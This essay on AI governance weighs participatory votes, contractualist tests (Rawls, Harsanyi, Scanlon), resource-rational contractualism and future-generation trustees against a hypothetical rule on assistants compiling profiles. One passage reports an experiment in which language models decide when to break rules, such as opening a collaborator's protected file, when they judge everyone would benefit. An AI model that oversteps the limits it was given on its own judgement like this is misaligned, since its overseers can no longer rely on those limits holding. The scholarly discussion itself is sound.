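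*Advancing AI Governance through Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas* (Hickok, Kakkar and Pielemeier, 2026) reports that the first Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, had more than 2,000 participants. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI ran side events and published a white paper. It also launched a collection of over 80 earlier public exercises on AI, which had involved more than 200,000 participants from over 95 countries (University of Sheffield, *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN*, 2026). In September it held workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies. By November, new co-chairs were planning the second Dialogue (Center on International Cooperation, *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, 2026). The campaign has been heard at the margins of the process, and its global assembly on AI is still a proposal.

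### A say at every stage

Both plans would bring people in to discuss what AI should do. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) apply *social choice theory*, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, to the whole process of making an AI system. People could also have a say in whether to build a system for a given purpose at all, what data to collect, how to label it, which design to use and what to train the system to aim for.

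This matters to outsiders because the training data may already contain their names and addresses by the time the company drafts a rule about profiles. A non-user who doesn't care about the assistant's manners could have strong views on that.

Bachmann and colleagues count everyone affected as a stakeholder, including the general public, and accept that campaign groups or regulators may have to speak for people who lack the expertise. Different groups might deserve different weights at different stages, and Bachmann and colleagues want people to set these weights democratically too, perhaps through a council advised by experts. Somebody must then decide who sits on the council. They leave such questions to others and deliberately propose no particular institution. They offer a way to compare voting methods once somebody has chosen the voters.

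### How the ten would vote

Suppose the company in the example accepts the all-affected principle and finds every outsider it can, and everyone votes in their own interest. We can leave aside for now who should vote on behalf of the person not yet born.

| Who decides | For the rule | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users only | 6 | 0 | Passes |
| Everyone living, one vote each | 6 | 3 | Passes |
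| All ten, one vote each | 6 | 4 | Passes |
| All ten, votes weighted by stake | 30 | 24 | Passes |
| All ten, each with a veto | 6 | 4 | Fails |

Despite the company's efforts, the four outsiders still lose 6 each, as they would have if it had never written to them. An assembly chosen by lot would probably do no better, because a fair lottery reproduces the proportions of the population it draws from. Of 100 people drawn at random from a population like the nine living people, about 67 would be users.

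Weighting votes by stake amounts to adding up gains and losses. If each vote counts for as much as the voter stands to gain or lose, the rule passes whenever total gains exceed total losses, and a company that already had the figures could skip the election. The outsiders would win only if each faced a loss of more than 7.5. Warren's version might favour them, since safety at home is an essential interest and curiosity about an old classmate hardly is. The rule would fail if each user's gain counted for less than 4, even though the same ten people would be voting the same way. The different result would come from a judgement about whose interests matter more, which somebody had to make before the vote.

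With the current figures, only the veto protects the outsiders. It applies the Roman maxim literally, which modern democrats understandably stopped doing, since somebody who stood to lose 0.1 could block a gain of 30 for everyone else. A veto also protects whatever is already in place. If the assistant were already compiling profiles, any one of the six users could veto a ban, and the outsiders would go on losing.

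A say is still worth something to people who expect to lose, because they might change minds. If two users heard from a neighbour who was hiding from a violent former partner and switched sides, the nine living people would reject the rule by 5 to 4. With a vote cast for the unborn person, a single switch would produce a tie. Supporters of citizens' assemblies rely heavily on this kind of persuasion, which a table of fixed interests leaves out. Users are the majority in this example, but worldwide non-users still outnumber them, so a global vote could go the other way. Users would then depend on the majority's goodwill, and they might want protection too if the next question concerned something that only they needed.

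The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to the all-affected principle with a case in which several people want to marry someone who loves somebody else. That person's choice affects all of them, perhaps deeply, but it would be wrong to let them vote on it. Warren replies that the point of democracy is self-government among moral equals, so nobody's preferences can entitle them to make an essential choice in another person's life.

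If that is right, it may be a mistake to put the profile rule to a vote. Six people who want to know a stranger's address affect that stranger's life, and the stranger's refusal affects them, much as a refusal of marriage affects the disappointed suitors. The stranger needs a right that keeps the address from being put to a vote. Somebody would have to decide whether an address deserves the same protection as a marriage, and if the company also puts that question to the ten people, the users can win by 6 to 4.

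## The view that a choice must be acceptable to everyone, asked or not

If the profile rule passes by six votes to four, the company can only tell the four who lost that they were outnumbered. Contractualists think it owes each of them a better justification, because they hold that a choice must be acceptable even to people the company has never spoken to.

Stark sorts versions of the test by how they describe the imagined choosers. Rawls and Scanlon build some morality into the description, for instance by giving people a wish to find terms that others can accept. Followers of Thomas Hobbes imagine choosers who are merely rational and well informed. Hobbesians also want rules that everyone can accept, but for a practical reason, because people who have no reason to comply won't comply, and then nobody else will either. That gives a chooser a motive to satisfy neighbours who could make trouble,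 but not someone who won't be born for years and whose cooperation nobody needs.

### The lost letter

Suppose the company writes to the two non-users at home, each of whom stands to lose 6, and one of the letters gets lost in the post. The person who receives a letter writes back to object. The other doesn't, because they know nothing about it. It would be very odd if a postal error made it acceptable to publish the second person's address, since that person stands to lose just as much whether or not the company hears from them. The company also hasn't heard from the non-user abroad or the person not yet born, for different reasons. Contractualists would include all of them in the justification because the rule affects their interests.

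Scanlon makes this easier in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) by working with what he calls generic reasons. We seldom know which people a principle will affect, so we should consider the reasons anyone in a certain position would have. The company needs to know what it is like to have an insurer who has read your mother's medical history, and many living people could tell it that, so it doesn't need the unborn person's opinion of the rule. Cormack (2019), in *Contractualism and Intergenerational Justice*, likewise starts from the claim that principles should be justifiable to everyone subject to them, including future generations, but also identifies obstacles to taking the method that far.

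A company that doesn't ask people still has to guess their reasons, and it will be tempted to guess in ways that suit it. It might assume that the non-user abroad would enjoy hearing from old classmates, when that person has spent ten years avoiding one of them. People who are asked can also refuse for a poor reason or for none, whereas an imagined person can refuse only for reasons that somebody has thought of. Stark quotes the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who writes that when we turn from what people accept to what they would accept, we stop looking at their will and look at the reasons they might have for using it one way or another.

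### Rawls and Harsanyi behind the veil

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society from an *original position*, behind a *veil of ignorance*. They know general facts about economics and psychology, but not their own class, talents or idea of a good life. They don't even know their society's level of technology, as Gabriel (2022) notes in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*. Nobody can tailor the principles to their own advantage, so whatever they choose should be fair.

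The people behind the veil belong to one society and one generation. Rawls dealt with other peoples in a separate theory, and with later generations through a principle of saving. Each chooser wants as many *primary goods* as possible, which are things useful whatever one's plans, such as rights, income and the social conditions for self-respect. Rawls argued that they would compare options by *maximin*, which means choosing the option whose worst place is best. An objection is therefore strong if it comes from the worst-off person. Under the profile rule the worst place is −6, and without it everyone stays at 0, so a maximin chooser rejects the rule.

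Rawls meant this reasoning for the *basic structure* of a society, its major institutions taken together, and would not have applied it to one company's privacy rule. Gabriel argues that AI systems are now part of that structure where they influence who gets bail, public housing, a loan or insurance. An insurer that reads profiles is at least close to these cases. Gabriel also suggests that a right to privacy may now belong among the basic liberties, which Rawls would not let anyone trade for economic advantages. If it does, the outsiders can object to the rule without relying on the figures.

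The economist John Harsanyi had proposed a veil of his own in the 1950s. His chooser assumes an equal chance of being each person affected, with that person's tastes as well as circumstances. A rational chooser in that position picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is simply the average across everybody:

(6 × 5 − 4 × 6) / 10 = (30 − 24) / 10 = +0.6

Having no rule gives 0, so Harsanyi's chooser adopts the rule. An objection counts only for its size, and a large enough gain to other people always outweighs it.

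Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about what it is rational to choose behind a veil of ignorance. Rawls thought that his choosers had no basis for assigning probabilities, cared little about gains above a secure minimum, and faced some outcomes that hardly anyone could accept. Caution makes sense under those conditions. Harsanyi thought maximin was absurd as a general policy. If you lived in New York and could choose between a dull, badly paid job there and a much better one in Chicago, following maximin would mean taking the dull job, because the plane to Chicago might crash.

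In the company's case, Rawls's first condition would hold only because the veil hides how many people gain. Anyone who knew that six people in ten gain could estimate their own odds. Whether to hide that number depends on how much it should matter, which is a moral question that no theory of rational choice can settle.

Harsanyi's verdict is also close. His chooser has a 60% chance of gaining 5 and a 40% chance of losing 6, so the expected gain is 3 and the expected loss is 2.4. Someone who minded losses more than 1.25 times as much as equal gains would reject the rule. Harsanyi would reply that properly measured utilities already include a person's attitude to risk, so it shouldn't be counted twice. That is correct only if the company measures utility his way.

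The verdict also depends on who is in the lottery. If the company leaves out the person not yet born, the average rises to (30 − 18) / 9, or about +1.3. If it discovers one more outsider who would lose 6, the average falls to 0, and with two more it is negative. A profile that lasts thirty years could easily affect more than one unborn person, so the company would need to know roughly how many before it could use Harsanyi's method, whereas a maximin chooser needs to know of only one.

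### Comparing complaints one at a time

Scanlon uses no veil of ignorance, so people know who they are and what they stand to lose, and each wants principles that others with the same aim could also accept. In the early formulation that Stark quotes, an act is wrong if it breaks rules that "no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced general agreement". According to Estlund, each party considers whether a proposal is acceptable in light of their own personal reasons, but without pressing those reasons so far that they ignore the burden on everyone else.

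To apply the test to the profile rule, the company would proceed roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that assistants may compile profiles, and find the person with the strongest objection to that. Any of the outsiders will do, with a complaint of 6.
2. Suppose that they may not, and find the person with the strongest objection to that. Any of the users will do, with a complaint of 5.
3. Compare the two. Since 6 is more than 5, an outsider can reasonably reject the rule.

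On this view, we don't add up different people's complaints. Scanlon gives the example of Jones, who is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station. Heavy equipment has fallen on his arm and is giving him painful shocks, and nobody can free him without interrupting a World Cup match that a great many people are watching. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones at once, however many viewers there are, because none of them has a complaint nearly as serious as his. Likewise, one outsider who lost 6 could reject the rule even if six million of the company's users each gained 5.

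Comparing individual complaints without adding them up is attractive when one side's complaint is far greater than the other's. Here they are close, at 6 for each outsider and 5 for each user. Scanlon tentatively considered letting numbers count when the harms on each side are comparably serious. A contractualist who did so could add up each side's complaints, get 30 for the users against 24 for the outsiders, and accept the rule. The outsiders are therefore sure to win only under a strict version of the test that never adds complaints together.

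The figure of −6 could stand for either a certain loss of 6 or a one-in-ten chance of losing 60. Contractualists disagree about whether to weigh the complaint everyone has beforehand, discounted by the chance of harm, or the full complaint of the person who is actually harmed. People would probably see leaks of medical records more in the second way, since most do little harm but a few lead to someone losing a job.

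Scanlon thought the strength of an objection can depend on more than how much welfare someone loses. It can also depend on whether a principle treats people unfairly, or whether they could have avoided the harm by choosing differently. Both considerations strengthen outsiders' objections. For example, a user can choose whether to look up a classmate, who has no way to prevent it.

### Refusals that don't count

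Estlund reaches a hypothetical test through consent theory. Consent theorists agree that consent is sometimes void, for example when someone extracts it with threats, and that we should then treat the person as not having consented. They never say the same about refusal. Estlund proposes that when it is wrong to refuse consent to someone's authority, the refusal may be void, and the person is under that authority as if they had consented. He calls this *normative consent*.

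The main example is a plane crash. A flight attendant who is trying to help the injured tells a passenger, Joe, that she needs him to follow her instructions. Joe would be wrong to refuse. If he refuses anyway, a consent theorist has to conclude that his wrongful refusal leaves her with no authority over him, which Estlund finds implausible. Her authority is also more than good advice. If she sends Joe for bandages when he correctly thinks they should secure the drinking water first, he should normally still fetch the bandages.

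A consent theorist can reply that consent is void only when something, such as a threat or a serious mistake, stops it from expressing a person's will. But then people could sell themselves into slavery if they really wished to. Most consent theorists don't accept that, so they already allow some moral limits on what a person's will can do, and they need to explain why no such limits apply to refusals.

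Estlund's most useful argument about people whom nobody has asked concerns Jodi, who never gets the chance to consent to an authority that it would be wrong for her to refuse. Although she can't have wrongly refused an offer that nobody made, if her refusal would have been void, her choice would have made no difference, and it is hard to see why not being asked should free her from the authority. The same reasoning would cover a person not yet born.

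Discounting wrongful refusals would not help the company much. Someone who declines to lose 6 so that others can gain 5 hardly does wrong, so the outsiders' refusals stand. Even some wrongful refusals keep their force. If a friend has lent you a car several times and you won't lend yours for a trip to the cinema, you behave badly, but your friend still may not take it. A refusal of sex also keeps its force, even if it is wrongful. Yet you can eventually ignore a flatmate who never lets you play music. Estlund admits he has no rule for separating these cases, but notes that voiding the refusal of sex or of the car would permit interference with someone's person or property, whereas the flight attendant's authority only puts Joe under a duty. If a home address belongs to the person who lives there, a profile looks more like the case of the car.

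The same paper contains a warning for companies that think their work is too important to wait for permission. Normative consent depends on whether people would be wrong to refuse, and a project's value does not settle that. If someone's religion is true, Estlund observes, a temple to its god might be enormously valuable, but you would still have no duty to obey the builder's commands. Saving a drowning person is different, because it would be wrong to refuse to help.

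### Several verdicts on one rule

Maximin and pairwise comparison both reject the profile rule, but they give different results for a milder proposal. Suppose the company could instead allow limited profiles, without home addresses or medical details, so that each user gains only 3 and each outsider loses only 1.

| Version | Full profiles (+5, −6) | Limited profiles (+3, −1) | Best of full, limited and none |
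|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chance (Harsanyi) | +0.6, accept | +1.4, accept | Limited |
| Maximin (Rawls) | Worst place −6, reject | Worst place −1, reject | None |
| Pairwise complaints (Scanlon) | 6 against 5, reject | 1 against 3, accept | Limited |

Under pairwise comparison, limited profiles win because the strongest complaint against them is only 2, the amount by which a user would be better off with full profiles. An outsider would be better off by 1 with no profiles. The strongest complaint is 5 if the company allows no profiles, and 6 if it allows full ones. Under maximin, the outsiders' losses decide the matter however small they are, which seems excessive if the loss is that a stranger can find out which year they left school.

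A company that announces its rule "would be acceptable to everyone" has therefore said very little until it names the version of the hypothetical test it used. It also has an interest in which version it picks, because a company that wants the profile rule can choose Harsanyi's veil and truthfully report that an impartial person would approve. Philosophers have arguments for and against each version, but reasonable people still disagree about them, and hypothetical tests were supposed to avoid that kind of disagreement.

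### A contract that nobody signed

Ronald Dworkin's objection to Rawls applies to all of these versions. He wrote that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". Any good reasons I would have had to agree to a rule, if asked, may also be reasons to enforce it against me. But the fact that I would have agreed is not a further reason, as my actual agreement would be. So whether or not the company has shown that its rule is fair, it gains nothing by adding that the outsiders would have accepted it.

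Stark grants much of this and gives an example. If I agree to pay someone $25 to weed my garden, he may make me pay. But if he weeds it without asking and then demands $25 because I would have agreed to that price, he has no right to the money, even if he is correct about what I would have said.

Stark replies that hypothetical consent doesn't need to bind people as a contract does. Most moral duties never rested on consent, so a theory of right and wrong can use imagined consent even though it binds nobody. In politics, Stark separates whether a principle is justified from whether anyone has to obey it. The Canadian government may be legitimate, for example, but an American at home has no duty to obey it. Imagined agreement can show that a principle is justified, but showing that people must obey it requires another argument. Rawls supplied one based on a natural duty to support just institutions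 that exist and apply to us.

The remaining objection is that imagined agreement adds nothing to the case for a principle. Stark accepts this if ideal choosers pick certain principles because those principles are already just. But Rawls held that the choice is what makes the principles just, much as the outcome of a series of fair bets is fair whoever wins. Estlund adds that the people behind Rawls's veil aren't thinking about justice. Each is trying to get the most primary goods, and what matters morally is what all of them could agree to. This seems a sufficient answer to the objection, but it does less to justify the choice of veil, which is made before anyone behind it chooses anything.

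Stark's defence succeeds by giving up what the company most needs, the right to decide for other people. In Stark's usage, a legitimate principle is simply a justified one, and consent can justify coercion only if it is actually given. The right to decide for others requires more than a justified principle, and Rawls's natural duty is unlikely to supply it, because outsiders have no duty to support a private company. The philosopher Thomas Nagel suggests that showing everyone has sufficient reason to accept a political system is as close as we can come to making it voluntary. Stark answers that surgery against your will is not voluntary, however good your reasons for having it. Nagel's suggestion is also easier to defend for a state, since nobody can opt out of having one, than for the company, which can do without a profile rule.

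The surviving part of this view justifies refraining better than it justifies acting. If an outsider could reasonably reject profiles, the company has a reason not to make them, and it needs no authority over anyone to refrain. If it makes profiles because the outsiders would agree, it is like the man who weeded the garden. This distinction doesn't help when a company can't simply refrain, as with questions about abortion. The company then needs a reason for whatever it does, and reasons that everyone could accept are probably better than reasons that only its customers could.

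### Contractualism for AI

Several philosophers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere have proposed this kind of standard for AI, but they differ on who must find a system acceptable. In the Rawlsian essay, Gabriel writes about the citizens of one society, who he says are entitled to a public rationale for AI systems that affect their life chances. A company therefore cannot justify such a system by its private goals alone. Developers must also test it before release and explain its performance in ordinary language. This would considerably protect the two non-users at home, but a person abroad affected by the same system is not a citizen and does not clearly get any of these protections.

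In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue that two popular aims for AI, following human intentions and being helpful, honest and harmless, are incomplete and lack the right kind of justification. Presenting the argument in Oxford in January 2025, Gabriel said that these approaches neglect the need to justify AI systems' actions to the people they affect, who hold different beliefs about value. Gabriel proposes aligning AI with principles that come out of fair processes instead. The people affected certainly include non-users and foreigners. A fair process may be real or imagined, but only an imagined one can include people who are not yet born.

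Gabriel doesn't treat imagining what people would accept as a replacement for asking them. In an interview with Nautilus, Laura Weidinger and Gabriel said that everyone affected by AI should have a say on its principles, and that researchers would have to ask people repeatedly because their views will change. Gabriel therefore partly agrees with the all-affected principle.

Fair treatment also depends on what counts as a claim. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that builds on Gabriel's earlier work, uses the philosopher John Broome's idea that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength, and recommends some randomness in algorithmic decisions. For the ten people, this might mean a weighted lottery. If the company added up the claims on each side, the profile rule would get a chance of 30 in 54, or about 56%. If it compared one user with one outsider, the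 chance would be 5 in 11, or about 45%. But for Broome a claim is something that others owe to a particular person, and nobody owes the users a stranger's address. If the users' gains are not claims, they get no weight in the lottery.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject adding up preferences altogether. They would align each system with norms suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and they want all the relevant stakeholders to negotiate and agree on those norms. A good human assistant would not compile a file on a stranger just because the boss was curious, so a norm of this kind might protect outsiders better than any total of preferences would. That protection depends largely on who counts as a relevant stakeholder. If the people who use assistants define the role, outsiders could end up with whatever protection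 those people think proper. And if the stakeholders must actually negotiate, the proposal is as demanding as the all-affected principle and faces the same difficulty with people who can't take part.

### Bargains that a machine can imagine

The most developed proposal, *resource-rational contractualism*, began as a theory in psychology. In the paper of that name, Levine, Chater and colleagues propose that much of our moral judgement approximates the bargains we would strike if everyone concerned could sit down and talk. That usually takes too long, so we imagine the negotiation, reuse old agreements or follow rules. They illustrate a good bargain with the *Nash bargaining solution*, which multiplies everyone's gains together and picks the arrangement with the largest product. Suppose two people divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Giving all ten to the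 second person produces the largest total, $20, but the product is 0 because the first person gains nothing. Giving five to each produces gains of $5 and $10, and the largest possible product, 50.

In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) adapt this for AI systems. Ideally, everyone a decision might affect would meet and negotiate. Since they can't, the system would choose among cheaper methods. It could simulate the negotiation, imagine what would happen if everybody followed a given rule, use weights that earlier bargains had set for each person's welfare, or just apply a rule. It would pick the method *m* that maximises

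E [ ∏ Δuᵢ(xₘ) − C(m, xₘ) ]

Here *xₘ* is the arrangement that the method leads to, Δ*uᵢ* is what person *i* gains from it compared with not cooperating, and *C* is the cost of using the method, including getting information from people. *E* denotes an expected value, which the system uses because it is unsure what others want.

They tried a simple form of this on four language models, using 240 cases in which an AI agent has to decide whether to break a common rule. In one, the agent needs a protected file that belongs to a research collaborator it can't reach. In the 120 easy cases, following the rule and simulating a bargain gave the same answer. In the 120 hard ones, breaking the rule benefited everyone, including the person the rule protected. Models told to follow rules used little computation but did badly on the hard cases. Those told to simulate a bargain got nearly everything right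 but wrote the longest answers. Models that first decided which method suited the case fell in between, with high accuracy and moderate computation.

The researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, using the contractualist ideal. The experiment is good evidence that models can reason this way when told to, but it can't show whether an actual collaborator would have minded.

The formula gives strange results when somebody loses. For the profile rule, the product for all ten people is 5⁶ × (−6)⁴, or 20,250,000, which seems very good. Without the person not yet born, it is 5⁶ × (−6)³, or −3,375,000. The sign changes because the product is positive when an even number of people lose and negative when an odd number do. Levine and colleagues intend the formula for arrangements that make everyone better off, so the profile rule doesn't count as a bargain. But an engineer would have to add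 a check for losers, and the check would protect only the people included in the calculation.

Even then, the outsiders can refuse a bad deal only if refusing leaves them at 0. The company can build profiles without their cooperation. If it would do so without a deal, they start from −6, and a rule that left them at −5 would count as a gain of 1. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that the psychological theory has this problem more generally, since people who would suffer more if negotiations broke down get less from the bargain. They also acknowledge that agreement may be unable to explain the conviction that everyone has equal rights regardless of bargaining power. Future people are permanently in the weaker position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* explains that living people can set back the interests of those who come later, and that this power relation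 is quite unlike the shifting ones between contemporaries.

The cost term further disadvantages people who are hard to reach. Finding out what someone abroad wants takes more effort than finding out what a user wants, since the user is already typing. A system that limits its effort will therefore tend to model the user in detail and rely on reasonable-sounding assumptions about the foreigner. The designers could correct for this by making the system spend more effort where the possible harm is greater, and the formula allows this because better information is worth more when the stakes are high. But the system would still need some indication that it was missing information.

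Levine and colleagues leave open who belongs in the bargain, such as whether children get a say when their parents decide who will collect them from school, or whether other countries get a say when one country sets its carbon policy. This gap is reasonable in a theory of how people think but more serious in a standard for AI, although the AI version at least starts from everyone potentially affected.

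Critics made several of these points in commentaries published alongside the psychological theory in June 2026. Lloyd, in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, argues that the theory cannot easily explain ordinary moral judgements about future people or animals. In *The missing moral content in contractarian models*, Rompikuntla and Shivnekar object that the theory conflates Hobbesian bargaining with Scanlon's kind of justification, and that unequal situations call for standards of fairness that go beyond strategic self-interest. Few situations are more unequal than that of the outsiders. Mullen and Bauman (2026), in *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism*, argue that egocentrism limits how well people can simulate a negotiation in their heads.

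Levine and colleagues replied in *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism* (2026) that the commentaries had clarified the theory's limits, and they revised the theory in response. The most constructive suggestion for AI came from Gabriel and Franklin, who had helped to write the AI version. Their *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?* recommends a modified theory centred on impartial deliberation, which would remove the advantage that strong bargainers have over weak ones. This would help the outsiders more than bargaining does, but how much more depends on the kind of impartiality. Deliberators who assumed an equal chance of being any of the ten would still accept the profile rule, while those who looked first at the worst position would still reject it.

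## Appointing trustees for people who cannot be asked

A company that works out what an unborn person would accept has to imagine that person's views itself, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. Advocates of trustees would give this task to someone else. In the vote among all ten people on the profile rule, one of the four votes against belonged to someone who did not yet exist, so a living person would have had to cast it.

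Future people can't choose their own trustee, so the trustee has to be someone they would accept. This is still a hypothetical test, but it applies to the representative instead of the rule.

### Speaking for people who cannot object

The political theorist Michael Saward describes representation as a claim. A politician claims to speak for farmers, for example, and the farmers can accept or reject the claim. On the more conventional view, a representative passes on information about a group's interests. Saward thinks that view gives the group too little chance to object that the information is wrong.

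In *Who Should Represent Future Generations in Climate Planning?*, Byskov and Hyams agree with Saward about ordinary politics. But people who don't exist yet can't accept or reject anyone's claim to represent them, so Byskov and Hyams propose a weaker test for cases where real acceptance is impossible, the *hypothetical acceptance criterion*. Under this test, a legitimate representative must be willing and able to represent future generations in a way that we can reasonably expect they would approve of if they could.

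They argue partly that this is better than having no criterion at all, but they rely more on a comparison with medicine. When a patient can't consent to treatment, a close relative may consent on the patient's behalf, but the relative must go by what the patient would have agreed to rather than their own preference.

The comparison is helpful but loose. A daughter deciding for her father has known him for decades and may remember what he thought of ventilators, though she may still guess wrong. Nobody has such memories of a person not yet born. Parents deciding for a newborn are a closer match, and Byskov and Hyams mention that representatives can owe duties to children who never chose them. These are *fiduciary* duties, like those of a lawyer who looks after a client's money.

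A strict consent theorist would still object that the unborn person has authorised nobody, and that seems right. The trustee can raise the unborn person's objections, but if the trustee approves the profile rule, the company can't claim that the unborn person has consented to it.

### Who would qualify

Anyone can claim that future generations would approve of them as a representative, so Byskov and Hyams turn that criterion into two that are easier to check. The first is experience similar to that of future people. A representative can hire scientists to explain drought, but not to supply the experience of living through one. The second is motivation to represent future people fairly. People who want status or power can fake this motivation, so Byskov and Hyams look for people who are likely to have it. They cite the psychologist Daniel Batson, whose work suggests that people often feel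 empathy for others with similar experiences, and that this empathy leads them to help.

For climate planning, both criteria favour members of communities that climate change has already harmed. One worry is that they might want quick relief, such as flood defences built on borrowed money that later generations must repay. Byskov and Hyams reply that the interests of harmed communities and later generations often coincide, since reducing inequality now also leaves later people less vulnerable. Another worry is that the worst-hit people live mostly in certain countries. Byskov and Hyams answer that each country could choose from its own worst-hit residents, such as victims of the 2021 floods in Germany, while international bodies gave extra weight to the worst-hit worldwide.

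Byskov and Hyams don't apply the criteria to AI, but one can try. For the profile rule, a good trustee might be someone an insurer rejected because of a parent's illness, or an adult whose parents posted their whole childhood online. For predictive policing, it might be someone who grew up in a heavily patrolled neighbourhood. A company would probably need different trustees for different rules, and Byskov and Hyams also lean towards choosing them issue by issue.

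The criteria work less well here than for climate. A flood in 2080 will be a lot like a flood in 2021, but AI may harm people in thirty years in ways that nobody has yet experienced. The criteria also select for people who have suffered. That is reasonable when nearly everyone in the future stands to lose, as with severe climate change, but many future people may gain from AI. Suppose a second unborn child will inherit the same illness as the first, and a doctor will catch it early because of the mother's profile. That child would be unlikely to accept a trustee whose main qualification was having suffered from profiles. The company could appoint one trustee for each child, but the right balance between them depends on how many future people will gain and how many will lose, which the company was hoping the trustees would help it work out.

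### Strong offices and short lives

Governments have tried appointing trustees for future people for about thirty years. Rose (2024), in *Institutional Proxy Representatives of Future Generations*, searched the world's liberal democracies and found 25 public bodies whose job includes bringing future people's interests into government, 16 of which still existed. Most could advise and publish recommendations but could do little if the government ignored them.

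Rose (2024), in *Can we represent future generations in myopic democracies?*, compared eight of the more independent ones, which are run by experts and not by serving politicians. Each got a score out of 21 for its formal powers, its access to lawmaking and the strength of its legal basis. The scores for five of them show the pattern:

| Office | Years | Score | Powers and independence | Outcome |
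|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary: Ombudsman for Future Generations | 2008–2011 | 19 | Could go to court; 34 staff; highly independent | Parliament replaced it with a weaker office |
| Israel: Knesset Commissioner for Future Generations | 2001–2006 | 15 | Could delay bills; 4 staff; parliament controlled the budget | Parliament left the post empty |
| Hungary: Deputy Commissioner for Future Generations | From 2012 | 13 | Reaches the government only through a superior | Active at the end of 2023 |
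| Wales: Future Generations Commissioner | From 2016 | 12 | Can demand answers to recommendations; 28 staff; no supervisor | Active |
| France: Council for the Rights of Future Generations | 1993–1995 | 6 | Two weak instruments; relied on government money | The government left its seats empty |

Israel's commissioner could examine any bill and appear before the relevant committee of the Knesset, the country's parliament. To keep politics out of the appointment, the law had a public committee nominate at least two candidates, none of whom could have been politically active in the previous two years, and the speaker chose one. The commissioner reviewed or initiated dozens of bills, but after one term parliament did not appoint a successor. The official reason was doubt about whether the commissioner could legitimately represent future generations. Setälä (2024), in *The Politics of Non‐Existence*,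 suspects that some of the commissioner's views had offended powerful present interests.

Hungary's ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints, had a place in the constitution, but a right-wing supermajority still reduced the office to a deputy's post. Weaker bodies also disappeared. The president of the French council resigned in protest at nuclear weapons tests, and Britain's Sustainable Development Commission, with 60 staff, closed in 2011 amid budget cuts. Every abolition happened around the time of a change of government.

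Rose concludes that offices of middling strength, which neither depend entirely on politicians nor ignore them, last longest. Eight cases are few for such a conclusion, and Britain's commission and Malta's Guardian of Future Generations had equal scores, yet only Malta's survived. The finding that the strongest offices don't last as long is more convincing, because politicians in Israel and Hungary reportedly objected to the offices' independence and power.

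Israel and Hungary created strong offices for future people under unpromising conditions, and in Israel the idea came from a single member of parliament. Some philosophers had doubted that anyone would do this, because voters and politicians who care too little about the future seem to have no reason to appoint somebody to stop them. An AI company might also be persuaded to appoint a powerful trustee, but these cases suggest that the difficulty would come the first time the trustee blocked something profitable.

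Rose measured the powers these offices had on paper and how long they lasted, not whether they made future people better off. In May 2024, Tasaki and Kameyama noted in *Considering Future Generations in Democratic Governance* that there were still relatively few assessments of which efforts had succeeded, or why.

The Welsh office is the one most worth following on AI. It has called for a pause on all AI data centres in Wales, and its latest annual report has a chapter on AI. It also still uses its formal powers, as in its *Section 20 Review* (2026) of Project Ynni. But the commissioner monitors Welsh public bodies, so an American company could ignore a recommendation about its assistant's privacy rules.

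### Ameerah's approval

The foreword to Future Generations Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) is in the voice of Ameerah, a ten-year-old living in 2050. She thanks the people of the past for clean air and difficult decisions, and tells them, "Because of you, Cymru [Wales] is top of the world." The foreword is harmless fiction, but only a representative of future people can write a constituent's thank-you letter without any risk that the constituent will object.

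The main objection to trustees is that the people they represent can't correct or dismiss them. Setälä distinguishes *misrepresentation*, which means getting future people's interests wrong, by mistake or on purpose, from *negligence*, which means failing to give those interests proper weight, even when everybody knows what they are. Living people can complain about either. But a politician can defend clean water, a disputed cultural tradition or the return of an empire in the name of future generations, and no future person can object.

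A trustee has to worry about whoever controls the budget and the next appointment. An office's survival is weak evidence that it does its job, because politicians have less reason to abolish an office that never bothers them. A company's trustee would be even more vulnerable if the company could end the arrangement at will.

*Democracy and Future Generations* (Blog of the APA, 2025) lists future people's inability to appoint representatives or hold them to account among difficulties it considers real but not intractable. Those who reply to this objection look for another way to keep a trustee honest.

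### Duties, courts and rivals

In *Representing future generations* (2010), the political philosopher Dennis Thompson accepts that future people can't hold their representatives to account, since those representatives will be gone by the time they are born. Some reformers would instead reserve seats in parliament for representatives of future people and have present-day voters fill them. Under one scheme, members of environmental groups would get a second vote for these seats, which gives up the principle of equal votes. Under another, everyone would get a second vote, but the government would have to decide which candidates genuinely represented future people.

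Thompson prefers to give the trustee a role with fixed duties and rely on people's tendency to adapt to their roles. Trustees' duties would be limited to protecting the democratic process, so that future citizens have at least as much ability to make collective decisions as we have. Thompson adapts this standard from Locke's rule that anyone who takes land must leave "enough and as good" for others. Trustees would only need to know that people in 2080 will want to decide about national parks, not whether they will want the parks.

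A narrow duty makes it easier to tell when a trustee has strayed from it, but it leaves the trustee with little to say about the profile rule, because an insurer who finds a hereditary illness in a profile can ruin a child's prospects without affecting anyone's ability to govern themselves. The trustee would have much more to say about how an assistant answers questions on elections. A company could widen the duty to cover any harm that later people cannot undo. That would include the profiles, but the trustee would again have to judge what future people will count as harm.

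Courts might check that judgement. Under Thompson's proposal, trustees could temporarily stop a government action that would seriously damage future democracy, and an independent court would then review their challenge. This deals fairly well with trustees who overreach, but does much less about those who never challenge anything, because the court would have nothing to review. Somebody else would have to sue over the neglect, as climate campaigners have sued governments. A trustee inside a company would have no such supervision unless a law or contract provided it.

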